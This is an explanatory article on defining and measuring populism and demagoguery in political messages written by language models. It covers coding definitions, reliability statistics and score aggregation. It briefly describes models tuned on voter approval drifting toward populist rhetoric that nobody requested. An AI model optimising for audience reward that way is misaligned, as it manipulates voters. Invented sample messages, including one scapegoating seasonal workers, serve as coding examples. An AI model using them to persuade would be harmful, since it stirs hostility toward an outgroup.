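# Measuring populist and demagogic rhetoric in AI-generated political messages

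## Populism, demagoguery and the problem of measuring them in AI text

Populist rhetoric, in the most widely used definition, sets a good common people against a corrupt elite. Demagogic rhetoric, or demagoguery, turns policy questions into hostility towards an outgroup, people the speaker treats as not belonging. Political scientists have coded populism in speeches and party manifestos for about two decades, but they have far fewer tested instruments for demagoguery. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also write political messages, and researchers have begun to score those messages for both kinds of rhetoric.

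An invented case shows what they are looking for. A county hospital is about to close its maternity ward, and a candidate for the state legislature has something to say about it. A plain statement might run:

> The maternity ward will close in June unless the state pays for it. I will vote for the $4 million a year it needs. My opponent voted against that money in March, and I think that was a mistake.

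A populist version:

> The maternity ward will close in June unless the state pays for it, and I will vote for the $4 million a year it needs. The insiders who run this state have never cared about families like yours. They look after each other and send you the bill. The decent people of this county built that hospital, and we are going to take it back from the crooks.

And a demagogic one:

> Ask yourself why there is no bed for your daughter. The seasonal workers have filled that hospital, and they will fill the next one. They take what you paid for and they laugh at you. As long as they are here, no mother in this county is safe.

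The plain and populist candidates want the same thing at the same cost. The populist one adds praise for "the decent people" as a single body with a rightful claim (people-centrism), condemnation of a whole class of self-serving insiders (anti-elitism), and a contest between decency and crookedness with nothing in between (Manichaean framing). The plain candidate also attacks someone, but criticising one opponent over one vote is not anti-elitism. The demagogic version leaves out the $4 million and offers only a group to blame, so a voter can no longer tell what the candidate would do about the ward. Real messages often mix populism and demagoguery. A candidate who accused the insiders of bringing in the seasonal workers, for example, would be using both.

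Scholars define populism differently, but *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues, 2025) finds that most now accept a common core, the view of politics as a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a conspiring elite. Populism in this sense has no programme of its own and can be combined with very different ideologies, so the populist candidate above could just as well have wanted to close the ward and cut taxes. A coder therefore learns little from the policy and has to look at how the speaker divides the political world.

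A working definition of demagoguery is rhetoric that replaces an argument about what to do with an argument about who is to blame. The group blamed may be poor or rich, foreign or native, and the speaker need not mention an elite. Definitions differ on whether the speaker's motive matters, and those that depend on motive are hard to apply when the speaker is a language model.

### Why anyone wants a score

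Campaigns already use these models to write to voters. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to a Washington Post article cited in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). These disclosures show who paid but little about what the campaigns wrote, and they omit free accounts. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes the New York Times on campaigns short of money that have rapidly adopted several AI tools, though many of the candidates have not discussed this publicly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that other campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

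Even early models could shift opinion a little. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments from late 2022 with 4,829 participants in the United States. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 typically moved support for a policy by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages by lay people.

Developers can also train a model to produce whatever an audience rewards. One project covered in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) used data from the Brexit referendum to tune models for engagement within polarised communities. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models on the choices of simulated voters and used GPT-4o to check the resulting campaign statements for populism. If a populist style wins approval, this kind of training could produce more of it even if nobody asked for it. Detecting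 such a change requires comparable measurements of populism from before and after training.

In that study, GPT-4o served as a model grader, a language model instructed to score texts by people or by other models. Researchers use model graders mostly to save labour. Jung and colleagues point out that human coders of political speeches need training, fluency in the language of the speech and many hours of reading, and a model can produce campaign statements faster than any team can read them. Model graders are also common outside politics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on language models, and found that 17.1% used a model as a judge for at least part of the scoring.

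### From a word to a number

Readers have to infer populism, sometimes from very little, because they can't observe it directly. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) compared speeches by French and Italian politicians with speeches by ChatGPT-4, looking at presuppositions, which are claims that a speaker treats as already agreed. When the Italian politician Giorgia Meloni promises to smash "the Euromonster", she presupposes that such a monster exists. Elly Schlein, another Italian politician, takes it for granted that there was only one tool to fight poverty when she complains that "they" cancelled it. A search for words like "elite" and "corrupt" would miss both sentences.

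Social scientists have long worked with concepts of this sort. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating AI systems, borrows a four-level scheme from Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2002). The top level is the background concept, everything people have meant by a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that also names the observable signs. They then build an instrument and apply it to texts to get measurements.

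For populism, the background concept includes a century of scholarship and the word's frequent use as an insult. The systematised concept might be the people-against-elite definition, with people-centrism, anti-elitism and Manichaean framing as its signs. The instrument might be a team of coders who score speeches from 0 to 2, and the measurement might be a score of 1.3 for one speech. Researchers use the term "construct" for what they have defined, which the score is supposed to reflect.

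Separating the levels helps when people disagree. A critic who thinks television presenters belong to the elite is disputing the concept. If the complaint is that the coders overlooked sarcasm, the dispute is about the instrument, and better training could address it without changing the definition.

The core of the instrument is the codebook, the written definitions, rules and examples that coders follow. Its writers have to choose a unit of analysis, the stretch of text that receives one score. A coder who scores the populist statement above sentence by sentence can't tell who "they" are in "They look after each other and send you the bill", which could describe an insurance company. Reading the whole statement makes this clear, but a single score for a whole text doesn't show which passage led to it. Jung and colleagues favour scoring the whole text because, they argue, populist ideas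 are diffuse and smaller units break them up.

Wallach and colleagues work through a related example, text that demeans social groups. The researcher picks the groups, lists linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and counts how often they occur in each output. A similar method could measure the hostile part of demagoguery, but the results would depend heavily on which groups the researcher picks. A codebook that lists immigrants and omits landlords, or the reverse, is biased toward counting more hostility on one side of politics.

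### Agreement between coders

Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or repeated runs, give the same text the same score. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that coders share instructions but work independently, and that the texts be a random sample, or close to one, of the material in question. Repeated runs of a single model grader are a weaker test because they show only that the grader is consistent with itself, and it will tend to repeat its mistakes too.

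The percentage of units on which coders agree is badly misleading when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 100 sentences and each marks 5 as populist, but only 2 sentences are on both lists. The coders agree on 94% of the sentences, even though they both marked only 2 of the 8 that either of them considered populist.

| | Coder B: populist | Coder B: not populist |
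|---|---|---|
| Coder A: populist | 2 | 3 |
| Coder A: not populist | 3 | 92 |

The two coders agree on 94 of the 100 sentences, but they disagree on 6 of the 8 that at least one of them called populist.

Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement figure that corrects for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, the coders disagree on 6 of 100 sentences, so Dₒ is 0.06. Dₑ is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 200 (10 "populist" and 190 "not populist") will differ, which is 2 × (10 × 190) / (200 × 199), or about 0.095. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.095, or 0.37. The coders agreed on 94% of the sentences, but chance alone would have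 produced about 90% agreement.

Alpha can be quite different at the same 94% agreement. If each coder had marked 50 sentences, 47 of them the same, they would again have disagreed on 6, but alpha would be 0.88. In a small example from Krippendorff, two observers agree on 6 items out of 10, and alpha is only 0.095.

*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) credits Krippendorff with the usual convention that an alpha of 0.8 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.667 up to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. This standard is hard to meet for rare categories. If the two coders had agreed on 4 of the 5 sentences each flagged, they would have agreed on 98% of the text, but alpha would still have been 0.79.

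Alpha also works for graded scores, where a gap between 0 and 2 should count for more than a gap between 1 and 1.2. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, from a political challenger as sure loser to the challenger as likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when calculated with the steps in order and 0.48 when calculated with them as unrelated labels, because most of the disagreements were only one step wide. An alpha for populism scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers computed. Sample size also matters. With 40 articles, the 95% interval around the 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

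### Errors against a reference

With a model grader, researchers usually want to know how well its marks match those of trained people. Suppose that the coders have settled their differences and agreed that 5 of the 100 sentences are populist. The grader flags 8 sentences, 4 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, here 4 out of 8, or 0.5. Recall is the share of true cases that the grader found, 4 out of 5, or 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

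F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a grader can't score well by flagging too many sentences. A grader that flagged all 100 would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, and its F1 would be below 0.1. Plain accuracy can reward flagging too few, since a grader that never flagged anything would label 95 of the 100 sentences correctly.

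Bean and colleagues used such a check in their own review, comparing GPT-4o mini's screening of candidate articles with human labels on a sample of 50, and reported an F1 of 84%. But whether an article introduces a new benchmark is a fairly factual matter. Wallach and colleagues stress that abstract concepts have no directly observable and universally agreed labels to check against. An F1 for populism therefore measures agreement with a particular group of coders, and any errors in their judgement carry over into the score.

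### Validity, and two words that double as insults

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is named after. It needs separate evidence, because coders can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. Researchers can check, for instance, whether a populism score rises and falls with other measures of populism, and whether it stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. AI research has often skipped this step. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with evidence of validity, and where the developers had defined what they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. These percentages come from coding that was not very reliable itself. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

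Wallach and colleagues want researchers to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new setting, and machine text is a new setting for an instrument designed for human speeches. Garassino and colleagues found that politicians and ChatGPT-4 used similar rhetorical strategies, but that the model's presuppositions were more uniform and relied on stock phrases. A codebook that works for parliamentary speeches might do worse on text like this. ChatGPT-4 is now old, though, and newer models may not show the same differences.

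The harder problem is that "populist" and "demagogue" name forms of rhetoric but are also what people call politicians they dislike, so a scorer may end up grading a message's political side instead of its rhetoric. Jung and colleagues raise this problem about surveys in which country experts rate parties, since the experts' strong prior views about who "counts" as populist often influence their answers. Language models learn from text full of the same prior views and probably pick up some of them.

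El and Zou's example of populist rhetoric, a model's phrase about "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", shows how easily this could happen. The phrase is inflammatory, but the enemy in it is a political camp, and it contains neither a virtuous people nor a corrupt elite, so whether it counts as populist depends on the rest of the statement. A scorer who dislikes the American right might mark it as populist without checking the rest, while one who shares the sentiment might pass it as ordinary campaigning.

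"The billionaires have stolen this government, and the people will take it back" and "The bureaucrats have stolen this government, and the people will take it back" use the same rhetoric, so a scorer who follows the people-against-elite definition should give them the same mark. Two coders with the same politics might both flag only the sentence that offends them, and their alpha would still be high. F1 doesn't detect this bias either, because it is the same whether a grader's false positives are spread evenly across parties or all fall on one. A difference between the parties' average scores doesn't prove bias, because one party's candidates may really talk this way more than the other's in a given year.

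## Choosing a definition of populism

Whether the sentences about billionaires and bureaucrats should be coded the same way depends on the codebook's definition of populism. Some scholars accept any elite as the enemy in a populist story, others accept only politicians, and scholars in one school would need to know who was speaking before classifying either sentence.

The most widely used definition comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde. In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, Mudde (2004) first sets aside two everyday meanings of the word. One is emotional, simplistic talk aimed at people's gut feelings, which he would call demagogy (in a looser sense than hostility towards an outgroup). The other is crowd-pleasing policy, such as a tax cut just before an election, which he would call opportunism. Neither meaning would make a workable codebook, because every party campaigns with slogans and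 coders have no rule for telling a simplistic slogan from a serious one.

### Populism as ideas and as discourse

Mudde defines populism as an ideology based on the claims that society is ultimately divided into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and that politics should express the general will of the people. Mudde calls populism "thin-centred" because it lacks a programme of its own. A coder would look for messages that speak of the people as one body, contrast them morally with an elite, and portray opponents as evil and not merely mistaken.

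Populism in this sense has two opposites, elitism and pluralism, which could supply examples for the bottom of a scale. Elitists also see a struggle between good and evil, but they put the elite on the good side ("leave housing to those who understand it"). Pluralists see many groups with different and legitimate wishes ("tenants and landlords both have a case"). Mudde leaves charismatic leadership and direct communication with voters out of the definition because they help populists but don't make someone a populist.

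Kirk Hawkins and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser later broadened this into what they call the ideational approach. According to *Populist rhetoric*, they treat populism as a political discourse about a cosmic struggle. This definition suits AI-generated text because coders can identify a discourse from the text alone, without having to judge whether its author believes it.

The discursive school reached a similar view by different reasoning. Its best-known theorist, Ernesto Laclau, begins his account in *Populism* with demands. Suppose the residents of a neighbourhood ask city hall for a bus route to their workplaces. If they get it, the matter ends, and a single refusal changes little. But if their neighbours have also asked in vain for water, housing and schools, the residents may begin to treat all of these as one grievance against one opponent. Laclau calls this linking of demands an equivalential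 chain. The chain divides society into the underdog and those in power, and it needs a named enemy such as "the oligarchy" or "the Establishment". As the chain grows, the symbols that hold it together become vaguer, until in the extreme case only the leader's name is left.

In *On Populist Reason*, Laclau (2005) argues that only the way a speaker joins demands together makes the talk populist, whatever the demands are. A coder would therefore look for several unmet demands, a common enemy and a slogan vague enough to cover them all. This definition is hard to turn into coding rules because it treats populism as "a way of constructing the political", whose effects cut across many phenomena, and so gives a coder little specific text to mark.

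Later members of the school have made it more concrete. De Cleen, Glynos and Mondon (2021), in *Populist politics and the politics of "populism"*, draw on Laclau and on work by Stavrakakis and Katsambekis. In their definition, populists make demands in the name of "the people" and set the people against an illegitimate elite, which supposedly neither represents ordinary people nor cares about their interests.

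Aslanidis (2020), in *Major Directions in Populism Studies*, tests rival definitions on William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for US president in 1896. Bryan is known as the original populist orator but never joined the People's Party, whose supporters were the first to be called "Populists". The Republican candidate, William McKinley, came from a humbler family and had campaigned "against the bosses". On the discursive view, Bryan was a populist because his speeches described a people robbed of its sovereignty by a self-serving elite on the eastern seaboard. Aslanidis finds the question of whether Bryan believed this story interesting but irrelevant to classification. By the same reasoning, a coder can classify a message from a language model without deciding whether the model believes anything.

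Aslanidis describes populism as a collective action frame, a way of interpreting events that combines separate grievances into one story and moves people to act on it. *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis, 2025) reduces this frame to positive references to "the people" and negative references to "the elites", both of which a coder can mark.

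In practice, coders using the ideational and discursive approaches pick out much the same passages. Stanley, who also regards populism as a thin ideology, credits Laclau with drawing attention to the antagonism between elite and people. Poblete (2015), in *How to assess populist discourse through three current approaches*, compares analysis in Laclau's tradition, whole-text grading and phrase counting, and finds that all three rest on a similar concept. They also share the assumption that populist discourse starts with a leader, which would be hard to apply to anonymous texts. Aslanidis disputes this, pointing out that American Populism began among farmers' alliances and only later gained a party.

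### Populism as strategy and as style

Kurt Weyland, a specialist in Latin American politics, defines populism by how a leader wins and holds power. A populist is an individual who relies on direct support from many mostly unorganised followers, with no strong party in between. In *Populism as a political strategy*, Weyland traces this approach to Max Weber's analysis of charismatic leadership. A coder using this definition would have to study the leader's organisation and following, because the words of a speech would be at best a clue to whether the leader is a populist.

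The strategic definition gives some unexpected results. According to Aslanidis, Weyland doubts that France's Front National is populist, because it is too institutionalised and too unsuccessful. Emmanuel Macron met many of the definition's criteria in 2017, with an outsider's persona, an anti-establishment message and a new party built around him, but coverage of the race treated Marine Le Pen as the populist.

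This definition can't classify a message that a model wrote for no particular candidate, though it may be useful for studying governments. If a real candidate used the message, a researcher could classify the candidate, but every other message from that candidate would then get the same classification. Two versions of a model writing for the same candidate would therefore get identical results, however differently they wrote.

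Other scholars treat populism as a style. Benjamin Moffitt's version combines an appeal to the people against the elite with bad manners and a sense of crisis, and it covers gestures and clothing as well as words. Pierre Ostiguy calls the style "flaunting the low", a display of coarse or popular manners that respectable politicians avoid. In written messages, a coder could mark slang, insults and alarm, but not accent, gestures or clothing. Axel Mueller (2019), in *The meaning of 'populism'*, objects that a popular manner doesn't distinguish populists, because politicians in every mass democracy need some street credibility.

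In 2007, Jan Jagers and Stefaan Walgrave defined populism as a communication style, a definition that works well on anonymous text. Their "thin" populism, which is unrelated to Mudde's thin-centred ideology, requires only that the speaker appeal to the people. "Thick" populism adds both hostility to elites and the exclusion of some outgroup. The thin version is easy to code but too broad, since a candidate who promises to "serve the people of this state" might qualify.

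### Disputes that change the score

Researchers who define populism in terms of the people and the elite may still disagree about whether it is a matter of kind or degree. Schedler's *Again, What Is Populism?* reports that Hawkins and a colleague scored the manifestos of 144 parties in 27 countries for populism on a scale from 0 to 2. Thirty-one parties scored above 0.5 and only five above 1.5. If a codebook requires a yes or no, the number of populist parties could be five or thirty-one, depending on the cutoff.

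Aslanidis (2016) argues in *Is populism an ideology?* that the ideological definition overlooks degrees of populist behaviour. Chalkidis and colleagues tested this on Donald Trump's campaign speeches. Their index of populist discourse nearly quadrupled between the 2016 primaries and that year's general election, and by 2024 it was slightly below its level in the primaries. They reason that a sincere worldview would have produced steadier speeches and conclude that the changes were strategic. But a sincere populist might also change emphasis between campaigns, so the result doesn't settle what Trump believes. It does show that a fixed label for a speaker hides large differences between texts. Mudde also acknowledges that well-known populists don't always use populist discourse. A graded score is the better choice for AI messages because a yes-or-no label would miss a model's shift from mild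 to strong populism.

Researchers also disagree about whether Manichaean framing is necessary. Mudde considers it essential because, in his view, populists treat opponents as evil and compromise as corruption. Chalkidis and colleagues require only people-centrism and anti-elitism, so they would count a speaker who calls the elite selfish but is willing to bargain with it. Requiring the framing excludes many ordinary reformers. But angry partisans of every kind also divide the world into good and evil, so the framing alone is weak evidence of populism. Survey data support treating it separately. In an American sample that Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen analysed in 2020, people's views about good and evil in politics were almost uncorrelated with their hostility to elites.

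Anti-pluralism, the claim to be the only true representative of the people, is another proposed requirement. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, whom Axel Mueller quotes, holds that populists are always anti-pluralist as well as anti-elitist. Müller contrasts the populist's "We and only we are the people" with the slogan of excluded groups, "We are also the people". Mudde's definition already contains much of this idea, since a homogeneous people leaves no room for legitimate disagreement. Axel Mueller argues that the definition need not list anti-pluralism separately because it follows from what populists believe about elections and legitimate authority. That may be right as philosophy, but coders see only the text, and a short campaign message might praise the people and condemn the elite without saying that rival candidates represent nobody. If the codebook requires an explicit claim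 of that sort, many messages that would otherwise count as populist will score zero.

Nativism, the view that a country should favour its native population over newcomers, complicates comparisons between left and right the most. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser observe that Europeans often use "populism" for hostility to immigrants, while Latin Americans often use it for clientelism (favours in exchange for votes) and economic mismanagement. Schedler considers the European usage a mistake because populists direct anger upwards at the powerful, while a speaker who attacks migrants or welfare recipients directs it downwards. Aslanidis notes that when the British politician Enoch Powell gave his "Rivers of Blood" speech against immigration in 1968, critics used words such as "racist", "demagogue" and "nationalist", but nobody thought to use "populist".

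Jagers and Walgrave's "thick" definition of populism includes the exclusion of outgroups, and some communication researchers use it. Hostility to immigrants then raises populism scores, mostly on the political right. It is cleaner to record nativism separately, as part of the ideology combined with populism, and to measure attacks on outgroups as demagoguery.

Schedler would narrow the concept in another direction, to attacks on the political elite of a democracy. Scholars already have words for hostility to big business or the Church, such as anticapitalism and anticlericalism. In Schedler's view, populists also go further than ordinary critics by portraying a working democracy as an oppressive system that its leaders have betrayed. Whether a statement is populist then depends on whether it is accurate, since someone who says the same about a real dictatorship is describing it correctly.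 A coder would have to assess the political system before scoring the sentence, which would be impossible for a message about an invented country.

### Combining the components

Suppose a coder scores people-centrism and anti-elitism from 0 to 1. One message gets 0.9 for anti-elitism and 0.1 for people-centrism, because it is a furious attack on bankers that hardly mentions the people. The overall score depends on the arithmetic:

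| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Both 0.5 | Both 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Minimum (the lower score) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Populist only if both reach 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |

The average gives the attack on the bankers the same score as a message that is moderately populist in both respects. This is reasonable if one component can stand in for the other, but not if both are necessary. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole is Greater Than the Sum of its Parts*, compare the second case to a mathematics word problem, which requires both arithmetic and reading skills, so a pupil who reads very well but can't multiply can't solve it.

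Wuttke and colleagues found that most studies of populist attitudes describe the components as jointly necessary but combine them with methods that let a high score on one offset a low score on another. This choice can change the findings. Using one set of survey questions in nine countries, they computed both an average and a minimum from the same answers. The correlation between the two scores was as low as 0.39, in France. Populist attitudes were associated with distrust of political institutions when scored by the average, but this relationship disappeared in eight of the nine countries when they were scored by the minimum. The average mostly reflected anti-elitism, and people who dislike politicians can be expected to distrust parliaments. On other sets of questions the two scores were much closer, with correlations of around 0.9 in Germany.

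These were surveys of voters, but the arithmetic is the same for texts. If training made a model's messages more anti-elitist and changed nothing else, their average populism score would rise, and researchers could report an increase in populism when only anti-elitism had increased.

The minimum follows most directly from the idea that both components are necessary, but it ignores the higher score, so 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.2 and 0.1. The product uses both scores and is zero whenever either of them is, but it lowers everything in the middle of the scale. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.25 and three give 0.125, so products from codebooks with different numbers of components aren't comparable. The geometric mean avoids this shrinkage but lets a high score partly make up for a low one. Wuttke and colleagues note that the United Nations adopted the geometric mean for the Human Development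 Index in 2010 to limit how far a country's success in one area could offset failure in another.

All of these rules depend on 0.5 meaning the same thing on each scale. Researchers sometimes try to ensure this by converting scores into distances from the sample average. But then a message's score depends on which other messages are in the sample, which complicates comparing a model before and after training. Clearly defining the points on each scale is safer.

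Chalkidis and colleagues compromise with an index that gives a sentence 1 point for either component alone and 3 points for both together. This rewards the combination without requiring it, so three sentences that only attack the elite score as much as one fully populist sentence. Their definition is stricter than the index because it requires the two components to work in tandem.

The score also depends on the unit of analysis. Chalkidis and colleagues give the example "The system is rigged. The people must rise up", in which each sentence contains one component of populism. Taking the minimum of the component scores for each sentence would give both sentences zero, while taking it over the whole message would count the two components together. To address this, they add a bonus for neighbouring sentences. Coders who grade a whole text from 0 to 2 have to combine the components themselves,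 so their codebook should include instructions for doing this.

### Three passages under each definition

The following invented passages all come from a city election in which rents are the main issue. The first speaker is on the left:

> Rents here have doubled in ten years. The people who clean this city's offices and drive its buses are its heart, and the city should be theirs to run. The property funds that own it are parasites, and anyone who makes deals with them is betraying his neighbours. On Tuesday the people take their city back.

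The next is on the right:

> Rents here have doubled in ten years. The people of this city voted twice to put local families ahead of newcomers from abroad on the housing list, and twice the politicians of both parties ignored them. They aren't bad people, but they look after their own careers first. The people's vote should be final.

The last speaker only attacks the party in power:

> Rents here have doubled in ten years, and the Civic Party has run the city the whole time. Its councillors lied about the housing budget and they are lying now. They are a disgrace. Vote them out on Tuesday.

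A coder might reasonably score them like this:

| | Left-wing | Right-wing | Attack on rival party |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centrism | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Anti-elitism | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Manichaean framing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ideational definition (minimum of all three) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discursive definition (minimum of people-centrism and anti-elitism) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "Thin" style (people-centrism only) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
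| Strategic definition | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Average of all three components | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The left-wing and right-wing passages are about equally populist under the discursive definition but far apart under the ideational one. The difference comes from the remark that the politicians "aren't bad people", which removes the struggle between good and evil. The attack on the Civic Party doesn't invoke "the people" and blames one party for its record, so it scores zero under every definition that can be applied. Only the average gives it a score above zero, because calling councillors liars and a disgrace counts as Manichaean framing.

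Other definitions change the order again. Under Jagers and Walgrave's thick populism, the right-wing passage is the only complete case, because it alone excludes an outgroup. Schedler would rule out the left-wing passage because its enemy is the property funds. The right-wing passage has the kind of enemy Schedler requires, but a coder would still have to check whether the two votes took place and whether they bound the politicians. An explicit test for anti-pluralism would rank the left-wing passage, which calls anyone who deals with the funds a traitor, above the right-wing one, whose speaker never claims to be the people's only representative. Moffitt's "bad manners" appear in "parasites" and "a disgrace" but not in the right-wing passage. A strict follower of Laclau might reject all three passages, because each speaker complains only about rents and doesn't link them to any other demand.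 Short campaign messages often stick to one issue, so this test would exclude many of them.

A coder with no political preference could find the left more populist under one definition and the right more populist under another. Researchers who choose a definition after seeing the scores can get either result. Choosing the definition before scoring prevents this. Publishing separate scores for people-centrism, anti-elitism and Manichaean framing also lets readers who prefer a different definition recalculate the total.

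## Defining and coding demagoguery

Coders who exclude hostility to immigrants from a populism score need another category for it. Demagoguery is the obvious choice, but it has few usable definitions. According to History News Network's *What Qualifies as Demagoguery?*, surprisingly few people have tried to define it precisely, and in 1984 the historian Raymond Arsenault resigned himself to the term's "inherent ambiguities".

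### Flattery, passion and deliberation

"Demagogue" began as a neutral word for a leader of the people in Athens in the fifth century BC. Athenians used it for both Pericles and Cleon, though later writers treated Pericles as the ideal statesman and Cleon as the standard villain. Ballacci (2025), in *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism*, gives Plato and Aristotle much of the responsibility for the word's hostile meaning.

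Plato doesn't use the word "demagoguery" in the *Gorgias*, but Socrates attacks the popular leaders of Athens there for pursuing their own interest, knowing nothing of substance about what is good for the city, and flattering the people instead of improving them. A coder could look for flattery in a speech, but the other two faults belong to the speaker and may leave no trace in the text.

Aristotle's account is easier to apply to a text. In the *Politics*, demagogues gain power by deepening the division between poor and rich. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle accepts emotion as a proper part of persuasion and objects only when it is unrelated to the matter under discussion. By this test, a candidate seeking support for a flood wall could describe a flooded kitchen but not a murder by a foreigner. To apply the test, a coder needs to know only what the speaker said and what the debate was about.

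The American political scientists James Ceaser, in *Presidential Selection* (1979), and Jeffrey Tulis, in *The Rhetorical Presidency* (1987), judged rhetoric by whether it helps or disrupts deliberation, meaning collective argument about the merits of a policy. On this view, according to Law & Liberty's *Between Demagoguery and Populism*, demagogues bypass deliberation with popular appeals to passion and don't offer reasons that citizens who aren't already on their side might accept. Some present the audience's anger as proof that they are right. Others rely on information that only they possess, as Senator Joseph McCarthy did with fabricated dossiers in the 1950s, or claim that "we" know what the country needs and owe dissenters no explanation.

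The definition doesn't require an outgroup, so it covers more than hostility. It also suits long speeches better than short messages. A thirty-word campaign text rarely contains an argument, so a strict coder would have to call most such texts demagogic. Tulis's distinction between soft and hard demagoguery helps here. As Youmans and Bahador (2022) describe it in *Framing Covid-19*, soft demagogues flatter the people and pose as their embodiment, while hard demagogues stir up anger at enemies and treat opponents as traitors. The soft type is close to people-centrism, which a populism codebook already covers, but the hard type needs a separate instrument.

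### Why scholars gave up the term

Research on demagoguery flourished in the 1950s and 1960s, when Hitler and McCarthy were recent memories. Rhetoric scholars had largely abandoned the subject by the late 1980s. In *Democracy, Demagoguery, and Critical Rhetoric*, Roberts-Miller (2005) finds few or no articles on demagoguery in rhetoric journals after a 1989 piece on Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam.

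According to Sarah Meinen Jedd's review of that article, scholars couldn't agree on a definition that avoided both treating detached, "objective" speech as the ideal and branding charismatic leaders of social movements as demagogues. Older definitions had relied on emotion, populism and spectacle, which movements also use to rouse people who have lost hope. Steven Goldzwig, who wrote the Farrakhan article, objected that a preference for order and civility can hide injustice and serve the powerful. Coders using a codebook based on those older definitions would give high scores to almost any protest movement.

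The word was also too common as an insult to work well as a research term. Gustainis (1990), in *Demagoguery and Political Rhetoric*, notes that Americans have used it as an attack word since at least 1808, and that writers have applied it to Jimmy Carter, Jesse Jackson and Joe Biden as well as to McCarthy and Hitler. Communication researchers mostly studied populism instead. Youmans and Bahador found 35 articles in the *International Journal of Communication* that referred to populism and none that mentioned demagoguery.

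Many older definitions also depended on motive. In Gustainis's review, the demagogue is a self-interested opportunist who cares little about the truth. Charles Lomas's 1961 definition combines "complete indifference to truth" with a primary motive of personal gain. Roberts-Miller objects that demagogues can be sincere, even when this hurts their own interests. For example, Hitler continued the Holocaust when it would have been shrewder to give the resources to the army. Theodore Bilbo, a senator from Mississippi, was politically safe as a defender of segregation but alarmed even his allies with a plan to send all African Americans to Africa.

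Coders cannot use motive to decide whether text from a language model is demagogic. The model is not seeking office. The person who requested the message has motives, but a sincere volunteer and a cynical consultant could type the same request and receive the same words, and a coder would then have to score identical texts differently. Indifference to truth is no better as a criterion. A coder who believes that language models have no concern for truth would have to count everything they write as demagogic, including a factual statement about a bus timetable, while one who believes the opposite would need evidence from outside the text.

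Gustainis lists seven techniques that scholars have attributed to demagogues: personal appeal, oversimplification, emotional appeals, specious argument, attacks on character, anti-intellectualism and pageantry. Coders could find most of these in a written message, but they would find them in ordinary campaigning too. Gustainis treats the difference as one of degree, since most politicians simplify and appeal to emotion, but a demagogue uses emotion to the exclusion of rational thought. Gustainis also reserves the word "demagogue" for people who use the techniques habitually, because even admired statesmen use them occasionally. Researchers could apply the same approach to a model by scoring each message and then calculating how often the model writes demagogic ones.

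### Roberts-Miller's two definitions

Roberts-Miller wanted a definition of demagoguery that would not automatically include angry protest. In 2005 she defined it as "polarizing propaganda" that leads members of an ingroup to hate and scapegoat an outgroup, largely by promising certainty, stability and an escape from the burden of freedom. Demagogues present two options, their own policy and an obviously stupid or shameful one, and treat everyone who rejects the first as an enemy. They offer getting rid of the outgroup as the solution to a complicated problem.

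A demagogic message can contain a true accusation against the outgroup. Soviet spies were working against the United States in McCarthy's time, but they weren't responsible for American setbacks in the Korean War. A coder therefore has to check how much the speaker blames on the group.

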